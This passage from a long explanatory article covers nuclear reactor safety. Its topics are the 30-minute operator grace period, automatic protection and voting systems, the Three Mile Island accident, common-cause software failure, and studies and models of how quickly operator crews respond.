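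ONR keeps the 30-minute rule for two reasons. First, it assumes that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without a full picture of what is happening. The risk of error then falls as they have more time to think. Second, ONR uses the rule to influence plant design. Designers who can't rely on operators for the first half hour have to provide automatic systems with enough capacity to last that long.

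Both reasons would support 20 or 45 minutes about as well as 30, and the choice depends on how much equipment a regulator thinks it reasonable to require. This gap in the justification matters less than the similar one in ANS-58.8 because ONR still expects the licensee to estimate the time for its own crew, and if the estimate exceeds 30 minutes, the longer time applies. A poor choice of number would mostly make automatic systems too large or too small.

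A fixed number also has practical advantages. Designers choose the size of tanks and pumps long before anyone has written the procedures or laid out the control room, when they can't yet time a crew's response. ONR accepts conservative assumptions early in a design provided the licensee tests them as the design matures, even if this means changing the design. An applicant also can't shorten a fixed period by moving an event into a more frequent class or by counting three manipulations as one.

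### Is it too long for simple, frequent events?

Using one grace period for every event ignores how easy some events are to handle. Lee and colleagues raised this objection to the Korean analyses, which gave a fairly common leak the same 30 minutes as a rare catastrophe.

The IAEA partly addresses this objection. For disturbances likely to occur during a plant's life, it recommends considering two complementary analyses. The first assumes that the ordinary control systems work and uses a realistic time for any operator action needed. The second relies only on the safety systems and makes the same pessimistic assumptions as the analysis of a design-basis accident. An applicant can therefore show how the plant would probably behave, but the pessimistic result must still stay within the limits.

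Critics can also cite the IAEA's warning that pessimistic inputs do not always produce pessimistic results, because their effects can cancel out, and that some lead to unrealistic sequences and timescales. An analysis in which trained operators watch a simple leak for 30 minutes without acting might be an example. The IAEA advises backing up the analysis of the more important scenarios with a best-estimate calculation, which uses the most realistic inputs available.

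On balance, the objection is stronger for simple events than for frequent ones. Operators probably recognise a familiar event sooner, but a fault that occurs every few years can still look like a different fault on the control panel. ONR justifies the 30 minutes for power reactors by the variety of possible faults and the difficulty of telling them apart. Its principles also cover other nuclear facilities, and it accepts that the period may have little value where the systems are simpler or only a few things can go wrong. In those cases, the licensee has to argue for a shorter time.

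### The crane driver and other people outside the control room

ONR would let a licensee credit a crane driver, for example, with reacting to an alarm in less than 30 minutes, because there is almost nothing to diagnose. The driver is already controlling the load when something goes wrong, only a few faults are possible, all are obvious from the cab, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

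In this example, the person should be directly involved in the task and get an unambiguous signal, with little or nothing to decide and no conflicting demands. The action should be simple, with everything needed for it at hand and clear feedback that it has worked. These conditions would rarely all hold for a control room operator in the first minutes of a reactor accident. At a nuclear chemical plant, the planned response to a fault may be for workers to leave the area, and the licensee may again justify a time below 30 minutes.

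Actions outside the control room can also take much longer than the standard period. For a task such as opening a valve by hand, ONR wants design-basis analysts to allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself. If briefing a technician takes five minutes and reaching the valve takes 30, the technician starts work at least 65 minutes after the alarm, which is later than the IAEA's example of 60 minutes. ONR accepts 60 minutes as a starting assumption early in a design, but warns that it may not be enough even on realistic estimates.

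### Older plants

Designers of new plants have little reason to rely on operator action in the first 30 minutes, because they can still add automatic equipment. For existing plants, ONR judges early operator actions case by case. The licensee has to explain why automating the action is not reasonably practicable, and then show that the crew can manage it with a margin for uncertainty, given its other tasks at the time.

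ONR expects such a plant to have alarms that operators can't easily miss or misread, simple actions with clear written instructions, and feedback that confirms each action has worked. Training should concentrate on the decision to act. ONR recognises that operators are under pressure when they have to decide whether to take a rare step that costs the company a lot of money.

### Probabilistic analysis and severe accidents

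The 30-minute rule does not apply to a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely accident sequences are and how much each adds to the plant's risk. Analysts use best estimates because exaggerating some delays could make the wrong sequences look most important. The same action at one plant can therefore have different times in the probabilistic and design-basis analyses. In the quick case above, the crew could start work at minute 16 in the probabilistic analysis but must wait until minute 31 in the design-basis analysis.

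The rule also excludes severe accidents, although the IAEA says analysts may keep some of the conservative assumptions about operators where practicable. ONR lets licensees claim early action to limit the damage, but tells inspectors to treat such claims with "considerable caution". Operators know these accidents only from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators that model them in a limited way.

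The power companies' requirements (EUR) set a longer grace period for severe accidents. The containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material if the core melts, must withstand any severe accident considered in the design for 12 hours without operator action, and designers should aim for 24 hours.

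## What the automatic systems must do alone, and what operators may do meanwhile

During the grace period, automatic equipment has to detect the accident, shut the reactor down and keep the core cooled without operator action. The crew can still use most of the switches in the control room, so regulators also need rules for what operators may do. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators reduced emergency cooling that had started correctly, and much of the core melted.

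### A large pipe break, second by second

A pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, heats its cooling water to about 300 °C and keeps it liquid at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a main pipe breaks, the water quickly turns to steam and most of it escapes within about half a minute. The times below are typical of safety analyses that assume both such a break and a loss of outside power, but they vary with the design.

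| Time after the break | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 seconds | Sensors detect low pressure in the reactor or high pressure in the containment, and the protection system orders a reactor trip and emergency injection |
| 2 to 7 seconds | The control rods drop into the core |
| 10 to 20 seconds | Diesel generators reach full speed, and tanks of water under gas pressure start emptying into the reactor |
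| 20 to 30 seconds | The reactor has lost most of its original water |
| 30 to 40 seconds | Emergency pumps reach full flow |
| 3 to 10 minutes | Water covers the core again and cools the fuel |
| 20 minutes or more | The pumps' supply tank runs low, and they must switch to water collected from the containment floor |

No crew could diagnose the break and start the pumps in 40 seconds. The pressurised tanks don't need a signal, because gas pushes their water out as soon as the reactor's pressure falls below their own. In a small leak, the pressure falls more slowly, and minutes can pass before it is low enough to start the pumps.

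The protection system is the part of this equipment that detects dangerous conditions and signals other devices to act. *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, a rule the NRC proposed in December 2025, repeats an older definition in which the protection system extends from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices it actuates. The wider term "safety system" also covers other equipment, such as emergency power supplies.

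### Four sensors and a vote

A single pressure sensor could fail to detect an accident, or it could give a false signal and shut down a plant that is operating normally. Designers therefore often install four sensors, each with its own channel of electronics, and set the reactor to trip when any two channels produce a trip signal.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to signal in a real accident and, over some period, a 1% chance of giving a false signal. A two-out-of-four system misses the accident only when at least three channels fail to signal. If each channel fails independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of this is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 1 in 250,000. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, using the same invented failure rates.

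| Channels needed for a trip | Misses a real accident | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Any two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

With four channels, technicians can take one out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote. A plant also has at least two separate sets of pumps, each with its own power supply, so that one set can do the job if the other fails.

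The protection system also has to be independent of the plant's normal controls. If both relied on one pressure sensor and it wrongly read high, the controls would open a valve to lower the pressure, and the protection system would not detect when the real pressure fell too far. One of the NRC's general design criteria, quoted in its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), therefore limits interconnections between the two systems so that safety is "not significantly impaired". Where they share equipment, NRC reviewers check that safety commands take priority.

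### Running to completion

IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires a protective action to finish once it has started. The 1991 edition has been binding on American applications for new reactors since May 1999, while older plants may follow earlier criteria. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, listed 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule adopting the 2018 edition.

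Clause 5.2 of the standard requires the sequence to finish once it starts, whether the equipment or a person started it, and allows only a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Without this rule, a brief signal could leave a valve half open. Injected water could also raise the pressure enough to clear the signal, which would stop the pumps and let the pressure fall again.

The clause still explicitly allows deliberate operator intervention and devices that protect the equipment. An automatic action can also be complete before the accident is over. A reactor trip is complete when the rods are in, but an injection order is complete in practice once the valves are open and the pumps are running, even though the core may need the water for many hours. At many American plants, operators can reset the injection signal after about a minute and then stop the pumps by hand.

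### Operators may start but not stop

British guidance goes further. Under paragraph 404 of the Safety Assessment Principles, operators should not be able to "negate a correct safety system action", but they should be able to start safety functions and deal with circumstances that threaten safety. ONR explains how this applies during the 30-minute period.

An operator who anticipates a problem may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, as long as this does not impair the system's correct action overall. If a system fails to start or performs badly, the design must not prevent the operator from restoring it or finding another way to make the plant safe. WENRA similarly forbids the protection system from blocking correct operator actions in a design-basis accident. But while a protection signal still requires a safety system that is working, operators should be unable to disable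 or "moderate" it, which includes reducing its flow. A licensee may let operators act early for commercial reasons only if it first shows that they could not undo a correct safety action.

Suppose the emergency pumps start in the first minute of an accident. If one stops, the crew may restart it at minute 3 without waiting for minute 30, but analysts still can't credit that restart in the safety analysis. If both are running and the signal persists, the crew should not be able to switch either one off, even if it is sure the reactor has enough water.

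The two kinds of action are treated differently because mistakes in one usually do more harm than mistakes in the other. Starting emergency cooling unnecessarily may shut the plant for days and wear the equipment, while stopping it when the core needs it can destroy the reactor. The restriction also covers the period when ONR expects operators to make the most mistakes.

Operators are free to restore a failed safety system, but they first have to know that it has failed. ONR therefore wants a clear and direct indication of whether a safety system has been called on, whether it has worked, and whether conditions have gone beyond what it can handle.

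### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while the reactor was running at 97% power. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which Jimmy Carter appointed and the mathematician John Kemeny led, reconstructed the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop, so the reactor loses its normal way of shedding heat |
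| Within seconds | The turbine stops, and a relief valve opens as the reactor's pressure rises |
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
| 13 seconds | The pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 14 seconds | Backup feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block their flow |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut back the other |
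| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor system starts to boil |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating badly |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a second valve behind the relief valve, which ends the leak |

The automatic systems tripped the reactor within seconds and started injection within about two minutes. According to the President's Commission, the operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and for long periods that day it was either off or too low. The commission concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. This is plausible because the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, and the pumps could deliver about three times that.

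The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure would be hard to control without the cushion. A high level there usually means that the reactor has plenty of water. But the stuck relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water rushed toward the leak and the level rose while the reactor was emptying. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

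Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been "relatively insignificant" if the operators had left the cooling on, but did not consider operator error the fundamental cause. The operators had done better than the national average in the licensing process, according to BTW Media, but their training and procedures had not prepared them for these conditions. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks like the one a stuck valve causes. There had also been a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interrupted injection as the pressurizer level rose. That reactor was at only about 9% power, and its core was not damaged.

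The requirement for completion would not have saved Three Mile Island, because the injection sequence had finished and the operators intervened deliberately. The British restriction probably would have kept the pumps running at first, since the pressure was still low enough to require injection when the crew turned them down. But it might not have been enough by itself, because the crew misunderstood the accident for more than two hours. A lock that opened after 30 minutes would have let them make the same mistake later, with more water in the reactor. They also needed better information. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of its plan for reviewing licence applications, lists requirements for control rooms to show relief valve status and core cooling. American emergency procedures now also require crews to check several conditions before they reduce injection, including how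 far the water is from boiling.

### When the automatic action is wrong

The same accident also shows why operators need to be able to intervene. The backup feedwater pumps started on time but delivered no water until an operator opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. British rules would class this as restoring a failed safety function, which operators may do at any time.

The British scheme is harder to apply when a safety system starts without cause, as in the mistaken injection at full power mentioned earlier, which the crew may have to stop within ten minutes. ONR's restriction protects a system that is "responding correctly given a current demand", but the equipment can't distinguish a real demand from a false one caused by faulty sensors. Locking the controls while any signal persists would prevent the crew from stopping an injection that the plant doesn't need. But if operators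 could override the lock whenever they believed the signal was false, a crew as confused as the one at Three Mile Island could do so when the signal was real.

Designers can reduce the conflict by making false signals rare, which is one purpose of the voting, and by giving the plant enough capacity to tolerate an unnecessary start. Someone still has to decide which mistake the design should make easier. The British approach favors leaving the safety system on. This seems right for most accidents at a power reactor, though a designer would need to check it for each system.

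NRC reviewers also have to consider partial failures. If only one of two sets of emergency cooling equipment starts and the display wrongly shows that everything has worked, the operators may need longer to find and correct the problem than if nothing had started at all.

### The same software in every channel

The voting calculation assumed that the four channels fail independently. If they all run the same program, one programming error can disable all four at once. Suppose one channel failure in a hundred comes from a fault that all four share. The chance of missing an accident is then at least 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, about 25 times worse than the earlier result. Adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would not lower that minimum, because it would have the same fault.

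This is common-cause failure, which regulators worried about long before plants used software. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to look for it. Digital systems make it harder to rule out because they can share networks, power supplies and displays, and because one computer platform may do jobs that separate equipment used to do.

Testing can rule it out only in simple devices. The NRC accepts testing alone as proof only if the applicant tests every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A device that reads four sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 280 trillion combinations of inputs. At a million tests a second, testing those combinations would take nearly nine years, not including the possible sequences.

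The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 has no clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 edition has one, but the NRC proposed to make only its first sentence binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The rest of the clause would be guidance, because the NRC now accepts more methods than it lists.

### Diverse backup

The traditional solution is diversity, a second way to protect the plant that is unlikely to share the fault. It might use different technology or perform a different function. For example, many plants have a separate system for when the reactor fails to trip. An applicant may count this system as the backup for a new digital protection system if the same defect could not disable both. The backup doesn't have to meet the full standards for safety equipment, but it has to be good enough to work reliably in the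 accident.

Under *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, whose current revision is the ninth, the backup may be automatic or manual. NRC reviewers may accept a person as the backup if the applicant shows that:

- people can perform the action reliably and in time, which takes a human factors evaluation;
- the controls and displays do not depend on the equipment that has failed;
- the operator can reach the controls, and they work in the conditions of the accident;
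- the operator has the indications and controls needed to keep the plant within its limits.

A manual start button is useless as a backup if its signal passes through the failed computer, so the NRC suggests connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the fault could disable. The displays need similar independence, since a shared fault could stop the pumps and also remove the information the crew needs to respond.

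Revision 9 sets no minimum number of minutes for operator action. Because an accident combined with a software failure is outside the design basis, the limits on the outcome are looser than usual. For the more common disturbances, the radiation release must stay below 10% of the dose guideline and the reactor cooling system must remain intact. For the rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the containment must hold.

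Even under these looser limits, a manual backup can't work for the large pipe break described above, which needs injection within about 40 seconds. An applicant could instead install a diverse automatic system. The NRC also says an applicant could argue that a big pipe would leak before it broke and that operators would find the leak in time. The applicant would have to support this with an analysis of the pipes, the leak detectors and the operators' procedures. Relying on leak detection would let operators act well before a break instead of seconds after it, but it gives no protection if the pipe breaks without warning.

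Since 2023, applicants have also been able to argue that a particular common-cause failure adds too little risk to need a diverse backup. The failure must raise the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, and that of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million. The simplest method is to assume that the software always fails when needed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a large break is expected once in 200,000 years at a reactor and nothing else could save the core. Assuming the software always fails then adds five in a million per year to the chance of core damage, which is too much. If the applicant can justify a 1% chance of software failure instead, the increase drops to five in a hundred million, which is well within the limit.

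The second result depends entirely on the 1%. Liu and Ma (2026), in a report for the NRC, still describe common-cause risks and reliability estimates for digital components as challenges. The NRC accepts a figure below 100% only if the applicant shows that the plant would still have adequate layers of defence. This requirement helps, but the number remains hard to check.

Whatever backup an applicant chooses for an individual failure, the NRC also expects independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most important functions. In existing American reactors, these functions include stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough water in the reactor, and sealing the containment and keeping it intact. An applicant may propose a different arrangement if the plant would be equally safe.

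### Who checks a digital replacement

These reviews happen when a company applies to the NRC, but 10 CFR 50.59 lets a licensee make some changes without asking first. In November 2026 the NRC published draft guidance that removes wording licensees had read as barring them from replacing a whole protection system this way. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the NRC said the old wording had given "a mistaken impression".

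The licensee would still have to show that the change meets the regulation's conditions, and under the draft, the assessment would still cover software common-cause failure. But if a replacement qualifies, the licensee could put the new system into service without NRC staff first approving its analysis of shared faults or its choice of a manual backup. The public comment period runs until about 20 December 2026.

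## Measuring whether crews act in time

The committee that drafted N660 had no data to support its minimum times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to supply some in a series of studies for the NRC, published between 1979 and 1984. Its researchers searched plant records, questioned operators and timed crews on training simulators. The three methods gave very different times for the same kind of event.

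### What the plant records showed

Bott and Haas began with a six-month study at five plant sites. No single document gave a full account of an event, and operators usually wrote up their logs once things were under control. In one case, a plant report recorded a relief valve opening at 22:00, but the supervisor's log put it at 22:08. Bott and Haas concluded that the valve opened at about 22:00 and that the operator probably realised what had happened at 22:08. Where they remained unsure, they used the longer response time.

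Their best data concerned inadvertent safety injection, in which the emergency pumps start unnecessarily and operators have to find the cause and stop them. They identified 56 such events at American pressurised-water reactors and found usable times for 44. The median response took 1.7 minutes, and 90% took no more than 6.0 minutes. The operators they surveyed expected to be much faster, with a median of 0.3 minutes and a 90th percentile of 1.25 minutes. Another table in the study gives the surveyed median as 34 seconds, which is still only a third of the recorded median.

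The gap was larger for a relief valve stuck open at a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam directly in the reactor vessel. Operators estimated that they would recognise the problem and try to close the valve in about 20 seconds, but the average in eight recorded events was 5.1 minutes. After explosions in the system that handles radioactive gas from the condenser, plants took 6.3 minutes on average to clear people from the area, although the safety analysis called for less than two. These averages come from only a few events.

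The survey also covered what makes an event hard. Most of the 30 operators from pressurised-water plants put the loss-of-coolant accident among the most stressful events, mainly because of its possible consequences. They most often named a broken steam generator tube as difficult to diagnose, because other faults have similar symptoms. Some operators also objected to the idea that they diagnose before they act, because they often respond to a low water level or a high pressure before they know what caused it.

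### Reading the slow end of the curve

When Bott and Haas plotted the 44 injection times, they got roughly the pattern of a lognormal distribution. In such a distribution, most times are short, a few are very long, and the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Two numbers define it: the median and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ. The plant figures give

σ = ln(6.0 / 1.7) / 1.28 = 0.98

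where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 90th percentile. The chance that a response takes longer than t minutes is then

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 1.7) / 0.98)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Time limit | Standard deviations above the median | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.80 | 3.6% |
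| 20 minutes | 2.51 | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.92 | 0.2% |

The first row matters in practice because a crew may have less than ten minutes to stop a mistaken injection at full power. The other two rows seem to support the 20 minutes in N660 and the 30 minutes in European rules, but they rest on almost no data. If the curve is right, 44 events should include one or two responses longer than ten minutes, and about 560 events would be needed to expect a single response longer than 30 minutes. The 0.2% therefore comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

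Chance variation in a sample of 44 has a large effect on estimates this far into the tail. The true σ could plausibly lie between about 0.78 and 1.19, which puts the chance of exceeding 30 minutes between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 130. Even that range assumes the events were independent, but one plant had more than 20 of the 56 injections, so some of the same operators probably appear several times.

A bigger problem is that stopping an unneeded injection is fairly simple, while a rare accident may be much more confusing. Suppose one accident in 20 misleads the crew so badly that the median response time is an hour, with the same σ. The overall chance of exceeding 30 minutes rises from 0.2% to about 4%, almost entirely because of the confusing accidents. An analyst with records of only the ordinary accidents could not detect this increase.

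At Three Mile Island, operators took 142 minutes to isolate the leak. Under the curve fitted to the injection data, the chance of a response that slow is about 1 in 290,000. The curve was fitted to a different accident and task, so this isn't a failed prediction, but the same objection applies to using the curve to justify a time limit for a rare accident.

### Crews on the simulator

Plants had too few accidents to supply the data, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory turned to training simulators. For pressurised-water reactors, its *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* covers ten teams and seven events. A larger Oak Ridge study with nearly the same title put 24 teams from one utility through 14 exercises.

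*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982), the boiling-water study, tested the reasoning behind N660 most directly. The researchers observed 24 teams from three utilities during their regular refresher training. Each team had four or five people and faced up to ten malfunctions without advance notice of what they would be. A computer checked the position of every switch four times a second. The researchers usually measured response time from the first alarm to the first significant action that fitted the malfunction.

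| Event | Class | Median | 95th percentile | Minimum diagnosis time in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Moderate frequency | 185 seconds | 387 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Condenser tube leak | Moderate frequency | 75 seconds | 322 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Feedwater pump trip | Moderate frequency | 10 seconds | 55 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Relief valve stuck open | Infrequent | 89 seconds | 350 seconds | 10 minutes |
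| Loss of outside power | Infrequent | 12 seconds | 55 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Damaged fuel | Limiting fault | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |

Response times did not rise with the severity of the event. Crews reacted fastest to damaged fuel, the most severe event, while the slower crews took longer than the standard's five minutes in two of the mildest. Beare and colleagues explained the differences by the information available. Damaged fuel set off a specific alarm and called for a simple, immediate response. To confirm the stuck relief valve, somebody had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder at the back. The loss of vacuum first appeared as a slow drop in the plant's electrical output. Response times for that event were measured from the fault, because nearly every crew reacted before the alarm.

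This is only moderate evidence against giving operators more time for severe events. The study included one limiting fault and two infrequent events. It also could not test whether fear slows people down, because the crews probably felt no special fear of a simulated event. Beare and colleagues had a stronger argument against using an event's rarity to measure its difficulty. Every operator trains for a large pipe break, though none has seen one in an operating plant, so familiarity depends more on training than on how often an event happens.

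The times also understate how long crews would take in a real plant. Crews on a simulator expect something to go wrong, and in one exercise eight teams reacted before the alarm sounded. The teams had more than the two or three people who usually run a reactor, and the recorded time was that of whoever acted first. If each of four people has an even chance of beating the typical operator's time, there is a 94% chance that at least one will.

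A quick first action could hide a failure. In the exercise with the early reactions, the controller for the water supply failed and the reactor's water level began to rise. The median response time was 12 seconds, but eight teams did not control the level in time to prevent an automatic shutdown. One team's recorded response, at 23 seconds, was to turn a switch that operators turn after a shutdown. The reactor was safe, but the action was recorded as a response to the original fault.

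### From the simulator to the plant

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had always planned to check its simulator times against real events. According to the laboratory, Memphis State University collected the plant data and a contractor, General Physics, collected the simulator data. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, reported that experienced operators were generally faster on the simulator and that their times varied less. In real plants, crews took much longer to respond to events that developed slowly than to sudden ones, and their times varied more. The simulator did not reproduce this difference. They thought this was probably because the exercises lacked the variety of circumstances in which real events happen.

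In *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, Krois and Haas (1985) reported that simulator and plant times differed by a factor of six to seven for experienced boiling-water operators. For relatively inexperienced pressurised-water operators, simulator times were sometimes as long as plant times or longer, though the times were more comparable when the plant records came from the plant that the simulator copied. Krois and Haas called these results suggestive. Operators often rounded times in their logs to the nearest minute, which makes it hard to measure a response of 20 seconds.

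All three kinds of evidence cover the stuck relief valve. Operators estimated 0.35 minutes, the simulator median was 1.5 minutes, and the plant records averaged 5.1 minutes. The measurements don't start and stop at exactly the same points, but that doesn't easily explain such large differences. If a factor of six also applied to the slower simulator crews, their 350 seconds would become 35 minutes, longer than the European grace period. This conversion is crude and might understate the slow responses because plant times varied more.

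Across all the events that Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky compared, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median. For a lognormal distribution, this corresponds to a σ of 0.98, the same value as for the injection data. So a designer who knows only that a typical crew needs six minutes should allow for one crew in 20 taking half an hour or more.

### Time-reliability curves

Analysts who estimate a plant's overall risk need a probability of failure for each operator action. They can read it from a time-reliability curve, which plots the chance that a crew has still not responded against the time since the alarm. The probability of failure is the curve's value at the time available for the action. The lognormal formula above gives one such curve.

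In 1984 G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed a well-known set of these curves, the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities. They drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who distinguished three kinds of behavior. In skill-based behavior, people carry out a practised routine almost automatically. In rule-based behavior they follow a procedure, and in knowledge-based behavior they have to work out what to do from their understanding of the plant. The HCR model gives each kind its own curve:

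P = exp(−[(t/T½ − C) / A]^B)

P is the chance that the crew has not responded by time t, T½ is the median response time, and A, B and C are constants. The analyst first adjusts the median for stress, experience and the quality of the control room. The last column below shows the results of the formula for a crew that has 20 minutes to respond and a median response time of five minutes.

| Behavior | A | B | C | Chance of no response in 20 minutes |
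|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1 in 220,000 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 in 120 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 in 27 |

The choice of category changes the answer by a factor of about 8,000, so it matters whether real crews fit the categories. EPRI tested this on training simulators in its operator reliability experiments. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* lists what the experimenters recorded, including plant conditions, the times of malfunctions, alarms and actions, and what observers and crews reported. The response times did not fall into the three categories. In a later version of the method, EPRI replaced the categories with lognormal curves, whose spread depends on how the required action relates to the signal that prompts it.

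The earlier Oak Ridge data are also hard to reconcile with the HCR curves. The formula predicts that a slow crew at the 95th percentile will take 1.7 times the median time for skill-based behavior and 3.6 times for knowledge-based behavior. On the boiling-water simulator, the ratio was more than five for the feedwater pump trip, which had a clear alarm and a simple response, and only about two for the loss of vacuum, which needed more diagnosis. The model predicts the opposite order. The ratios are imprecise, with about 20 teams per event, but this evidence does not justify using 1 in 220,000.

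Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed an older approach, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which breaks a task into steps and assigns each a probability of error. If a task has two steps and operators get each one wrong 1% of the time, they fail the task about 2% of the time. Kozinsky and colleagues objected that this method concentrates on visible actions, such as turning switches, and doesn't estimate how long the task takes. A curve of response times does cover timing, but a crew that quickly does the wrong thing may count as having responded.

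### IDHEAS: two ways to fail

The NRC's current method combines the two approaches. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* covers accidents inside the plant, external events such as floods, and the use of portable emergency equipment. It calculates the chance that a human action fails as

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the chance that the crew fails even though it has enough time. To estimate Pc, the analyst considers failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, and coordination between teams. Conditions such as poor displays or unfamiliar events make each kind of failure more likely.

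To find Pt, the analyst treats both the time needed and the time available as uncertain. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes on average and has 35 on average, and both times follow bell curves with a standard deviation of five minutes. The average margin is 15 minutes, and its standard deviation is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 minutes. The crew runs out of time in about 1.7% of cases. An analyst who treated the 35 minutes as exact would get 0.13%, which is too low by a factor of about 13.

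If Pc is 1%, the total chance of failure is 2.7%. Doubling the available time to 70 minutes would make Pt negligible, but the crew would still fail 1% of the time unless the extra time also reduced Pc.

The answer depends heavily on how the analyst describes the slow crews. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that analysts typically use a single figure for the time required, which can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. The shape of the distribution matters too. In one example, the NRC compares a normal distribution, or bell curve, with 60 seconds available in a confined space, which may be reasonable for a short physical task. But a normal curve through the median and 90th percentile of the injection data would put the chance of exceeding ten minutes at 0.7% instead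 of 3.6%, and of exceeding 30 minutes at practically zero. It would also give a 31% chance of a response before the alarm.

The method rests on much more data than N660 did. The NRC has arranged evidence on human error in 27 tables, two of which cover how much the time required varies. But many experiments still cover only part of a crew's job. Yang and colleagues, for example, studied how long individual control room tasks took a single operator following procedures on a simulator. They left out communication between operators, decisions without a procedure, and work elsewhere in the plant. Adding up such times would give a useful first estimate for a procedure, but it would omit the time a real crew needs to agree on what is happening.

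### Enough time and still the wrong action

At the end of the Oak Ridge program, Kozinsky and colleagues concluded that response time alone was not a sufficient basis for deciding what to automate. They argued that a crew with enough time can still fail, though too little time may guarantee failure. That last point is nearly true by definition, although a fast crew may succeed in a time too short for an average one.

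The second half has good support. Krois and Haas reported that crews left out about 5% of the required steps the researchers checked, and that a crew's error rate had no apparent relation to its response time. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, because the researchers generally counted any departure from the procedure as an error. Three Mile Island is a clearer example, because the operators acted quickly on a mistaken diagnosis and then took more than two hours to correct it.

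However, the Oak Ridge experimenters measured how long crews took without varying how long they had, so the results do not rule out a benefit from extra time. A slow crew might be careful or confused, so its error rate is weak evidence of what the same crew would do with another 20 minutes. Kozinsky and colleagues themselves observed that operators make many errors but also correct many of them, which takes time.

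Extra time helps most when the crew can see that something is wrong. At Three Mile Island, a longer grace period would have helped more with the closed feedwater valves, which an operator soon noticed, than with the stuck relief valve, which the panel light concealed. Similarly, Beare and colleagues thought the most important requirement in the draft of N660 was that operators have clear information when they need it.

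### How a licensee proves an action time

Chapter 18 of the NRC's review plan, which covers human factors, sets out four stages for justifying a credited manual action. In the first, the licensee analyses the task, calculates the time available, estimates the time required and adds a margin for uncertainty. It can use ANS-58.8, interviews, operating experience and computer models to do this.

Next, the licensee checks the estimate before relying on a full test. Operators may talk through the procedure at a table, walk through it at the real controls or a mock-up, or practise part of it on a simulator. A walk-through can show that two consecutive steps are at opposite ends of the control room, or that the person who has to open a valve is already busy elsewhere.

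The third stage uses complete crews on a simulator that matches the plant. Their average time should be no longer than the original estimate, and every crew's time plus the margin should be shorter than the time available. In the invented cooling example from earlier, the crew has 44 minutes and the estimate is 21. Suppose the licensee sets a margin of ten minutes and tests five crews:

| Test | Crew times (minutes) | Average | Slowest crew plus margin | Result |
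|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 19, 20, 22, 24 | 20.4 | 34 | Passes |
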